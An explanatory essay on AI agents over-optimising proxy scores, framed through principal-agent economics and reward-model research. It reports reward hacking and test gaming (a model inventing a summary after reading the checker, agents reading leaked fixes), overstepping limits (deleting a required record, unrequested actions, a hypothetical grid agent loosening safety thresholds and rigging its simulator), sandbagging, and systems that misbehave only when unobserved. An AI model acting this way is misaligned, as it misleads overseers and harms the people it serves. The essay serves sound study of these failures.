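# AI agents that over-optimise a proxy objective, and how to oversee them when their type is hidden

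## Proxies, effort and hidden types: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf, such as writing and running code, answering customers or managing an inbox. A training process usually cannot compute what people want from the work, so developers train agents on a score that serves as a proxy for it. Over-optimisation happens when an agent puts so much effort into raising the score that the people it works for end up worse off. Developers often have to choose tests, limits and rewards without knowing what the agent is aiming at, which makes oversight harder.

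In one fairly harmless case, OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward designed to encourage "Nerdy", an optional playful personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them, and later training data included outputs full of creatures. OpenAI doesn't report how much worse the answers became, but it considered the problem serious enough to remove the reward and filter the data.

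In economists' terms, the *principal* is the person or organisation the AI system works for, whether the developer who trains it or the user who gives it a task. The *agent* is the AI system, which decides how to do the work. *True value* is what the principal actually gets from the work. The *proxy* is the measurable score that the developer uses in place of true value to train or reward the agent. For the Nerdy personality, the proxy was the reward signal and the true value was an agreeably playful answer. The general danger, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes worse once someone optimises against it.

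The gap between proxy and true value can arise in a user's instruction as easily as in a training reward. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers a user who tells an agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The balance is easy to check, but the instruction doesn't specify whether any platform will do, how often the agent should report back, or whether it may pass work on to other agents. Kolt draws on both economics and the law of agency. In law, the word "agent" implies a relationship to which both sides have assented, while the economic model requires only delegation and a possible difference of interests. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with linking reward design in AI to the principal-agent problem in economics.

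*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) strictly defines over-optimisation as a regime in which more proxy reward means less true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a longer process, in which the proxy score keeps rising while real quality first stops improving and later falls. The flat stretch needs a separate name, *plateau*, because extra effort there is wasted but does no harm. Experiments with reward models (networks that learn to score outputs as people would) track how true value changes during this process.

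### Three things called effort

*Effort* means how hard the agent pushes on the proxy, but researchers measure at least three different quantities under that heading.

*Training pressure* is the amount of optimisation that the developer applies to the model before release, and it produced the goblins. *Work on a task* is the computation that an agent uses for reasoning, tool calls and rounds of checking during a task. Many models now have a setting for this, ranging from "low" to "max". *Breadth of action* is the range of things the agent does during the task, including things nobody asked for. *SNARE* (2026) describes "overeager" coding agents, which complete the stated task and also perform unauthorised actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem of authorisation, because users rarely list what is off limits and the agent has to infer it. Breadth of action is separate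 from work on a task, since an agent can overstep after very little thought or think for an hour without doing so.

The developer sets training pressure and the user sets the dial, though the agent decides how to use what the dial allows. Breadth depends partly on the software around the model. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a benchmark of roughly 7,500 runs and reports substantially more unrequested actions in products with permissive frameworks than in a product that asks before it continues.

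A finding about one sense of effort may not hold for another. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) illustrates this with eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users do not intend. In one, the model must complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. The prompt describes a loose check that looks for a correctly formatted answer to every task. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and then made up a summary of the missing article.

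The team compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the developer had made the later model from the earlier one by a process that included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. Raising reasoning effort had a much smaller effect. All six models in that test gamed more on average at "high" effort than at "low", but for three of them the error bars overlapped, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning went with less gaming. The training result was therefore a poor guide to the size of this effect, and sometimes to its direction. Part of the increase after training may also reflect ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat at all.

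As a model puts more effort into a task, the kind of work it does also changes. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at several effort settings. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. In one software benchmark, the project's history could expose the official fix, and GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. In a separate task to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote the repository's history, deleted a record it had to preserve, and failed, while the lower-effort run passed. That failure is only an illustration, because each of these agent tasks ran once per setting.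 When the researchers repeated runs on another benchmark, cases where a model passed at lower effort but failed at higher effort appeared about as often as chance would produce them.

### Hidden action and hidden type

A principal can be in the dark about what the agent does or about what the agent is.

*Hidden action*, also known as moral hazard, is the problem that arises when the principal cannot see what the agent does. An everyday example is an employee who slacks when nobody is watching. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates the problem with a gold mine. A find is worth either $2,000 or $500. Hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three, but the owner sees only the gold. On a fixed wage the miner gains nothing from working hard, so he shirks, and the owner's expected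 profit is $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for the larger find and nothing for the smaller, the miner has enough reason to work hard, and the expected profit rises to about $1,433. The miner shirks because effort is a burden to him, but a similar calculation can lead an agent to do too much when effort is almost no burden to it.

With *hidden type*, or adverse selection, the principal does not know what kind of agent it is dealing with, even before the work starts. In the used-car market, for example, only the seller knows whether a car is sound. Buyers come to expect bad cars and won't pay what a good one is worth, so the owners of good cars eventually leave the market.

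Closer monitoring or payment by results helps against hidden action, while hidden type calls for *screening*, a procedure that reveals types by making them behave differently. A full log of an AI agent's actions would remove the hidden action but could still leave its type hidden, since an agent that aims at the real goal and one that aims only at the score may produce identical logs for months.

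AI agents present both problems. Rauba and colleagues point out that an agent works from material in its context window that its supervisor may never see, and that its explanation for a decision may not match the reasoning behind it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives a simple model of what can result. The agent chooses a level of effort that the principal can't observe, then claims success or failure. If nobody verifies the outcome and claiming success earns any bonus, the agent maximises its payment by claiming success, whatever happened.

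### What a type contains

An agent's *type* is the set of lasting private characteristics that govern how it behaves. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, write it as *t* = (*A*, *u*, *h*, *π*). *A* is the set of actions the agent can take, *u* is its payoff from each action in each state of the world, *h* is its belief about which state holds, and *π* describes the information it will receive before it acts. The agent's aims are in *u*, and its abilities to act and to find things out are in *A* and *π*.

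This list has no separate entry for the cost of effort, although *u* can include it if an "action" specifies how much work to put in. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* gives it its own parameter, *c*. In that paper, an effort level *e* between 0 and 1 costs the agent ½*ce*², so each further bit of effort costs more than the last. An agent with a small *c* will put in more effort than one with a large *c*, even if they have the same aims and abilities.

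Asking whether an agent is "aligned" therefore covers only part of its type. A poor test score might mean that the agent cannot do the task, or that it is *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below its ability). Bergemann and colleagues note that in most settings an AI system's preferences depend on its instructions, so a type is best understood as "lasting" only for a given set of instructions, not for every use of the same model.

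### Two readings of "AI preferences"

Bergemann and colleagues offer two ways to understand the claim that an AI agent has preferences. On the literal reading, preferences are rewards. Training rewarded some outputs over others, and the model now optimises for something as a result. They admit that it is often hard to say what, because early training rewards a model simply for predicting the next fragment of text and later training modifies those rewards in complicated ways. On the other reading, "preferences" is shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are stable and consistent enough, a theorist can represent them *as if* the system were maximising a utility function, much as economists model shoppers without examining their brains.

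A theorist who accepts the literal reading can argue that the agent produced goblins because goblins are part of what it optimises for, that inspecting the network might locate this aim, and that the aim will keep operating in situations nobody has tried. Any of these substantial claims could be false. The as-if reading commits the theorist to less. It supports predictions about how an agent with a given pattern of choices will respond to a new rule or reward, without requiring a view about how the agent works internally, but the predictions fail if the choices are incoherent or the pattern changes in new circumstances.

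The as-if reading is enough for most of the economic theory. It also fits a selection effect that Bergemann and colleagues describe. If developers retrain or withdraw the systems they catch misbehaving, the systems that remain will tend to be those that misbehave only when oversight is weak. Their behaviour would look strategic even if none of them understood its situation.

Neither reading guarantees that an AI agent will respond to a bonus as the miner does. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, accept the analogy between an AI agent and the utility-maximising agent of economics, and even see an advantage in it, because people can program or train the AI agent's "utility". But they warn that its responsiveness to incentives is less clear than a human worker's and depends on its training and fine-tuning. The miner wants money, but a theorist has to find out what plays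 that role for a particular model.

### Why the developer may not know the type

A developer can write the training code, choose the data and set the reward, and still not know what the finished agent aims at. Training selects behaviour by reinforcing whatever leads to high-scoring outputs on the training data, and quite different aims can lead to the same outputs on that data.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. The two policies agree on all the training data but disagree on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to catch, which is where the principal most needs the agent's help.

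A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both on every distribution of data that the developer trains on. Suppose one of these objectives is the intended one, and the best policies for the other do very badly by it somewhere outside training. A training method that does not distinguish among agents that perform optimally in training may then produce an agent with the wrong objective. The problem is worse if the engineer's labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, because every agent that performs optimally under that feedback predicts the engineer's verdict, including the mistakes.

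Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization* that trained systems can competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations even when the specification was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a well-known example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. No one could have told from its training record whether it had learned to get the coin or to go to that spot.

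The theorem about correct labels establishes only a possibility. Real training methods are probably not equally likely to produce every agent that does well. They may favour some aims over others, and a developer who understood this tendency could use it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict from an agent's training history which goal it will pursue in unfamiliar settings. It reports a good fit with only a few parameters, but for agents that learn to seek one or two goal objects, not for anything like a commercial coding assistant. The theorem also covers only training that depends on behaviour alone, so it does not rule out methods that look inside the model.

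A developer may also not know what its own reward favours. OpenAI wrote the Nerdy reward but did not know that it favoured goblins until staff compared outputs with and without the creatures. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training.

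## Why cheap effort leads to excess instead of shirking

Unlike the gold miner on a fixed wage, an agent that pursues a score gains from every extra point, so it has hardly any reason to stop if effort is easy for it. Whether it does too little or too much depends on how the burden its effort places on it compares with the burden on the principal.

### A worked example

A small, invented numerical example makes the comparison exact. It doesn't describe any real system, and its numbers were chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. Effort here means work on a task.

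The agent chooses an effort level *e*, and the proxy score equals *e*. True value is *e* − ½*ke*². The subtracted term is the harm from extra effort that the score leaves out, such as a larger computing bill or unrequested changes that someone has to undo. This harm grows with the square of effort, so the first few units do almost no damage, but each unit does more than the last. The agent's own cost is ½*ce*², the same form as in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*.

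A proxy-seeking agent maximises the score minus its own cost, *e* − ½*ce*². Each extra unit of effort adds one point to the score, but costs about *ce*, which rises with *e*. The agent stops where the two are equal, at *e* = 1/*c*. By the same reasoning, the principal wants it to stop at *e* = 1/*k*. The agent therefore does too little when *c* is larger than *k* and too much when *c* is smaller.

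With *k* = 0.1, the best effort is 10 and the most the principal can get is 5. Four agents that differ only in their cost of effort produce these results:

| Agent's cost *c* | Effort, and so proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 40 | −40 |

The agent with the highest cost shirks, and the principal loses a quarter of what it could have had. The next agent does exactly the right amount, but only by luck, since it cares no more about true value than the others do. Halving the cost again eliminates the benefit of the work, and halving it once more leaves the principal 40 worse off than with no agent. In general, the principal loses by delegating whenever *c* is below half of *k*. The score doubles at every step, so a principal who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

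The loss from shirking is also limited, while the loss from excess in this example is not. An agent that does nothing delivers 0, so the principal loses at most the 5 it hoped to gain.

### When the principal does not know the agent's type

A principal who knew *k* and *c* could tell the agent where to stop. Suppose instead that there are two equally common kinds of task, and only the agent can see which kind it has. A *light* task needs little effort (*k* = 0.2, best effort 5), while a *heavy* task rewards much more (*k* = 0.05, best effort 20). Also, 80% of agents are faithful, meaning that they choose effort to maximise true value, and 20% are proxy-seeking with *c* = 0.025. The principal cannot tell them apart.

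| Agent | Light task | Heavy task | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | effort 5, value 2.5 | effort 20, value 10 | 6.25 |
| Proxy-seeking | effort 40, value −120 | effort 40, value 0 | −60 |

With no restrictions on the agent, the principal expects 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × (−60) = −7. It would do better to use no agent and get 0, even though four in five agents would serve it well. The used-car market fails in the same way. Delegation breaks even only if the share of proxy-seeking agents falls to about 9.4%.

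A score of 40 would reveal that an agent is proxy-seeking, because a faithful agent never scores above 20. The figure of −7 assumes that nobody acts on the score until the work is finished and the damage is done. A proxy-seeking agent that expected someone to act on its score could also stop at 20, which is what a faithful agent scores on a heavy task.

The 20% is an assumption, and it may be too pessimistic for current systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions, though misalignment can still show in other ways. It expects this to change once agents act for many different people and organisations. However, an agent in the example is proxy-seeking if it pushes on the score harder than its user would want, even if it has no hidden agenda. A model might do this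 after training that rewarded the score too heavily.

### Agents that shirk

The argument depends on *c* being low, and for some AI agents it isn't. The company that runs an agent pays for its computation, so effort that is no burden to the model may still be expensive for the provider. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies an agent that privately chooses which language model to use and how much effort to spend, while the principal sees only the finished output. Billing by the token (the fragment of text in which providers measure usage) gives such an agent too little reason to put in effort that the principal cannot see. The paper proposes a linear contract instead, which ties payment to a measure of performance at a fixed rate. When that rate rises past a threshold, the agent's best choice switches from one model to another. The threshold is calculated from the real performance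 of six pairs of open-weight models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, but the contracting is simulated.

Experimental evidence also suggests that models themselves shirk. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game in which a model can either answer its own question for 0.35 points or give up those points, plus a fee, to look up a hazard hidden in a partner's case. In one version, scripted partners ensure that the team succeeds if the model does the lookup. Success is worth one point in total, of which the model receives a share. The lookup is always worth doing for the team, but a model that cares only about its own points should do it only if its share exceeds 0.35 plus the fee.

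OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely. It never did the lookup when its share was just below the break-even point, and always did when its share was just above. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra was nearly as consistent, doing the lookup in none of 405 decisions just below that point and 404 of 405 just above it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the break-even point, but it did the lookup in 46.3% of all the decisions where doing so lost it points. Fable 5, also from Anthropic, did so in 97.9% of them. Both Anthropic models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so the extra lookups weren't simply arithmetic mistakes. In their visible reasoning, they sometimes put the partner's safety ahead of their own loss.

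Fable 5's apparent generosity did not carry over to the full game, in which its partner was another model instead of a script. There, Fable 5 made lookups in 55.6% of cases with no fee, but in only 5.6% with a fee of 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol still made lookups in 98.9% of cases with a fee of 0.15, but in only 4.4% with a fee of 0.40.

These results show that some models do less useful work when the fee for it rises, as the worked example predicts for a rise in *c*. They don't show that effort carries a high penalty for models in ordinary use. The game's rules set the fee, and most users impose no such fee on careful work.

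Another of Malenfant's results is harder to fit into the example. He used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its game score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while lookups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the standard game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. The new instructions relied on this pattern, so the agents could avoid the hazard without looking it up. When Malenfant changed the pattern, team success fell to 12.5% and then to zero. The optimised agents had shirked the effort of looking while still reaching the maximum score. A model with a single level of effort cannot represent this, because the result depends on where the agents direct their effort.

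### What a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain how excess effort might cause damage. In their model, the principal wants more of each of *L* attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent unlimited increases in all of them. The designer gives the agent a proxy that covers only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to improve that proxy. Effort here is how far this optimisation has run, which makes it closest to training pressure.

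Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is straightforward to measure, engagement and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The best allocation sets each attribute to 5, for a true value of 20. An agent that fully optimises the proxy raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero. This raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 but lowers true value from 20 to 14.1.

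The main theorem concerns much larger losses. Pick any level of utility, however low. Under two conditions, an agent that keeps optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually leave the principal at or below that level:

- For every utility level, the states of the world that are both feasible and at least that good must form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad.
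- At least one attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough.

The proof starts with the set of feasible states that give the principal at least the chosen level of utility. By compactness, one of these states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the agent can raise its score further by slightly reducing an attribute the proxy omits and moving the freed resources to one it includes. The highest scores therefore lie outside the set, so any agent that keeps raising its score must end up outside it, whatever optimisation method it uses.

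Both conditions matter. The first holds, for instance, if each additional unit of an attribute adds less value for the principal relative to the resources it uses, and some technical requirements are met. The second can easily fail. If the damage in the worked example could never exceed 10, an effort of 40 would be worth 30 to the principal instead of −40. The loss in the recommender example is also limited, because the sum-of-squares budget gives the agent no reason to push diversity or well-being below zero.

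The theorem also doesn't establish when the outcome turns bad. A principal might stop the agent long before that point, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid a bad outcome. If the agent can hold every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy matches the principal's preferences over the rest, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But nobody has a list of the attributes the agent must hold constant. The principal can instead keep revising the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement for a while after each revision, provided that the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the principal can react. Without the assumption about waste, the best worst-case strategy is to switch the agent off immediately.

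### Whether neglect of unmeasured qualities is inevitable

An agent can fail its principal by putting the same amount of effort into the wrong things. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort toward the ones their employer can measure. Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They claim that any optimised agent, whatever its training method, will inevitably put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation does not cover.

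In the model, the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the *N* qualities of a piece of work, with diminishing returns to each. The principal gives quality *i* a weight *w*ᵢ. The agent gives a measured quality the weight *λr*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is the quality's weight in the reward and *λ* is how far the agent follows the reward instead of the principal's aims. It gives an unmeasured quality only (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ.

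Suppose accuracy and clarity matter equally, and the amount of each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, the best split is 50 each, for a total value of 14.1. If the reward covers only accuracy, with *r* = 1 and *λ* = ½, the agent gives accuracy twice the weight of clarity, so it splits its effort 80 to 20 and produces a total value of 13.4.

The axioms do not support the word "inevitable". Under one axiom, an evaluation compresses *N* qualities into fewer than *N* numbers, in any way. The model includes the further assumption that some qualities receive no weight in the reward, which does not follow from the axiom. For example, a single score that counts accuracy and clarity equally satisfies the axiom because it compresses two qualities into one number, but an agent that maximised it would split its effort 50 to 50.

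Wang and Huang answer a possible objection about single scores by arguing that one number can guide the agent in only one direction and leaves every other direction uncontrolled. This is true, but it does no harm if that is the direction in which the principal's value rises. In their model, the principal's value is a single number calculated from all the qualities.

If the score's weights differ from the principal's, the agent will misdirect some effort, and this is true of almost any practical score to some degree. How much it matters depends on the score. The loss is smaller if work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. There is no loss with a faithful agent, for which *λ* is zero.

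The proven result also concerns falling short of the best outcome, not over-optimisation in the strict sense. Doubling the budget in the accuracy example raises true value from 13.4 to 19.0, even though the agent still neglects clarity. Wang and Huang conjecture, but do not prove, that a sufficiently capable agent might start to undermine the evaluation itself, so that more capability leaves the principal worse off.

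The framework is more useful for predicting which way an agent will err. A developer can compare each quality's weight in the reward with its value to the principal, and expect too much effort on qualities where the first is high relative to the second. For example, if human raters struggle to tell a pleasing answer from a correct one, the reward will overvalue pleasing answers and the agent will flatter its users.

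Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. This count treats every interaction as equally important, though, and a good test of the finished work may cover many of them at once. If they are right, the same model will do worse on unmeasured qualities when it has more tools. Researchers could test this prediction, but Wang and Huang leave that to future work.

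### Capable agents and fixed objectives

An incompetent agent can do only limited harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. If it acted at random, it would probably fail even to get a change accepted. Most outages come from protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so a highly capable agent could loosen the thresholds, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

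The paper defines an outcome as catastrophic if its expected value falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. One is the value of acting with no knowledge of either the environment or the designer's wishes, which is useless but fairly harmless. The other, normally far lower, is the value that results when a highly capable agent optimises a reward unrelated to those wishes.

The main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that a proxy must contain about the designer's true preferences if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

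information in bits ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. *D* is a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it grows as the value of optimising an unrelated reward approaches zero. Roughly, the designer has to identify a safe outcome and enough alternatives that at least one will be achievable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the designer needs about a million of them.

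The bound can be huge or manageable. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the value from an unrelated reward (with an allowance for its variability) is 0.01, and *p* is one in a million. Then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gets a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. Those are illustrative guesses about the long-run future of a software system, and the conclusion depends heavily on them.

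The theorem also treats the value of each outcome as independent of every other, so learning that one blackout is bad gives the agent no information about the next. In an extension, the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and the bound keeps the same form but may be smaller. Both versions assume that the proxy depends only on outcomes and never changes, and that the agent maximises it exactly. Developers usually stop training early and release a model that no longer learns. The paper leaves open whether such a model poses the same danger.

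A second theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Here, effort is training pressure, represented by how far the agent may move from a harmless starting policy. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy with a moderate level of pressure will do better than the harmless baseline, as long as some of the equally good uninformed policies can turn out better than others in practice. Similarly, in the worked example, true value rises until effort reaches 10 and then falls. But the theorem shows only that a good level of pressure exists for a suitably chosen proxy, so a developer who wants to cap the pressure still has to find out where to set the cap.

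### When effort has other uses

An agent may also hold back because it would rather use its resources for something else. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns a proxy score, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. The owner knows that the agent values both the firm's profit and the score but cannot dictate how the agent uses the capacity, so the problem is hidden action, not hidden type.

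If the agent puts only a small weight on the score, the profit it would lose by diverting capacity exceeds the gain, so it diverts nothing and its behaviour doesn't reveal that its objective is misaligned. In Pinter's numerical example, zero diversion is possible as long as the weight on the score is at most 0.020. His formula implies that doubling the firm's capacity, with everything else unchanged, would lower that limit to about 0.011. An agent that behaved well when computing capacity was scarce could therefore start diverting it to raise the score once it became plentiful. Abundant capacity has the same effect as a low *c* in the worked example.

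Market prices limit diversion somewhat. When agents across the economy divert more capacity, firms demand less labour and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives each agent a reason to divert less. But Pinter assumes that diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income without affecting the agents' scores. As a disaster becomes more likely, profit becomes a weaker reason to do useful work, so agents divert more. With a weight of 0.023 on the score, the same economy can settle with about 3% or about 87% of capacity diverted, depending on what the agents expect one another to do.

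Owners in an extended version of the model can pay for verification that weakens their agents' incentive to divert. More spending on verification does not always help. When every firm verifies more, agents do more useful work, firms compete for workers, and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, and some of the diversion returns. Pinter finds that a small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still leave people better off. An owner acting alone has too little reason to make that shift, since much of the benefit of a lower shared risk goes to other firms.

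No data yet show how large these effects are. Pinter asked four commercial language models to suggest values for the main parameters, and their 12 central answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, and that the shared risk would add little to this. These answers are guesses, and he treats them as exploratory. In two of the 36 alternative scenarios the models supplied, the probabilities of disaster were about 68% and 83%.

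### Agents abler than their principals

Economists developed principal-agent theory mainly for relationships between people and firms. It can handle an agent who knows more than the principal, as a doctor or mechanic does, but it much less often covers an agent who can think of actions the principal would never have thought of. Most models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take and is uncertain only about which one it took or which type of agent it is. This assumption rules out the kind of surprise that worries many people about advanced AI, such as the altered simulator at the electricity company.

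Adding a harmful action that the principal has overlooked doesn't help the model much. If the agent is assumed to gain from the action, it follows almost immediately that the agent takes it and the principal suffers. Whether a real system has such an action depends on that system and can't be determined from contract theory. Standard models also assume that someone can enforce the agreement, which is doubtful if the agent can tamper with the evidence. Their results are sensitive to detail as well. In the worked example, a limit on the damage was enough to change −40 to 30.

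These models can still be useful even though their conclusions follow quite directly from their assumptions. The same is true of the theory of supply and demand, which is a good way to think about prices. The more serious question is how much a given model requires the principal to know. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require fairly little, because they treat the agent as a black box and assume only that it will keep raising its score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* likewise doesn't require the designer to foresee the agent's methods. The tradeoff is that both theories describe what happens at the extreme, after unlimited optimisation or with a supremely capable agent, and give little guidance about the agents that companies use today.

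The worked example gives definite numbers because its principal knows, among other things, how common proxy-seeking agents are and how much effort they exert. A real developer would have to estimate both, and small errors matter. If proxy-seeking agents stopped at an effort of 30 instead of 40, the principal would expect −0.25 instead of −7.

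## What happens to true value as training pressure rises

Theory shows that optimising an incomplete proxy enough can lower true value, but it gives developers little idea of how much is enough. To find out, researchers have trained language models increasingly hard against a proxy and measured the quality of the models' output. In these experiments, effort means training pressure.

### Training against a reward model

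The proxy is usually a reward model. To make one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a person or another AI model picks the better response in each pair. The developers then train a network to score responses so that the preferred one in each pair tends to score higher. The standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

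A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that the judge picks A, and a two-point lead to 88%.

Developers can use the finished reward model in two main ways. In *best-of-n selection*, the language model being optimised, called the *policy*, writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy, so the developer can only choose from responses it would already write. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to make responses like those that scored well more likely, which can lead it to responses it would almost never have written before.

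### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure of how far optimisation has moved a policy from its starting point is *KL divergence*:

KL = average of log(new probability of a response / old probability of that response)

The average is over responses sampled from the new policy. KL is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on responses that used to be rare. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits.

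*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A policy answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 gets the higher reward. If the developer samples two answers and keeps the better one, the result is 1 with probability 0.75. The KL divergence from the original policy is then 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13 nats.

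For longer responses, there is a convenient formula. Rank everything the policy could write by score, and let *u*, between 0 and 1, be a response's position in the ranking. An ordinary response is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of *n* lands below *u* only if all *n* responses do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so it is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as an ordinary response to land near *u*. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

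KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

At *n* = 256, this is about 4.5 nats. KL grows very slowly with *n*, and even 60,000 responses give only about 10 nats.

Many researchers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In the 0-or-1 case, KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers the developer samples. The formula is accurate when each possible response is so improbable that the same one rarely turns up twice, which is a reasonable assumption for an essay but not for a yes-or-no answer.

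Developers also use KL to restrain reinforcement learning. The algorithm maximises the reward minus *β* × KL, where *β* sets the strength of this *KL penalty*. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward usually arrives at the end of a response, while the penalty applies to each token. A token that is ten times as probable as it was at the start of training adds about 2.3*β* to the penalty.

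Training that reached the best possible policy would multiply each response's original probability by e^(reward/*β*) and then rescale. If one response's reward were one point higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities would grow by a factor of about 2.7 with *β* = 1 and about 22,000 with *β* = 0.1.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for later experiments. Measuring over-optimisation takes many human judgements, which are expensive, so the team replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. Its score, the *gold reward*, stands for true value. The gold model chose between the responses in 100,000 pairs, and the team used 90,000 of those pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and used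 the gold model to check whether the responses were really improving.

Gold reward rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With *d* for the square root of KL, and *a* and *b* for constants fitted to the data, two curves described the results:

- best-of-n: gold reward = *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constant *b* determines how quickly the damage builds up, and it was smaller for larger reward models. The best-of-n curve has the same shape as true value in the worked example, *e* − ½*ke*², with *d* in place of effort. Gold reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL.

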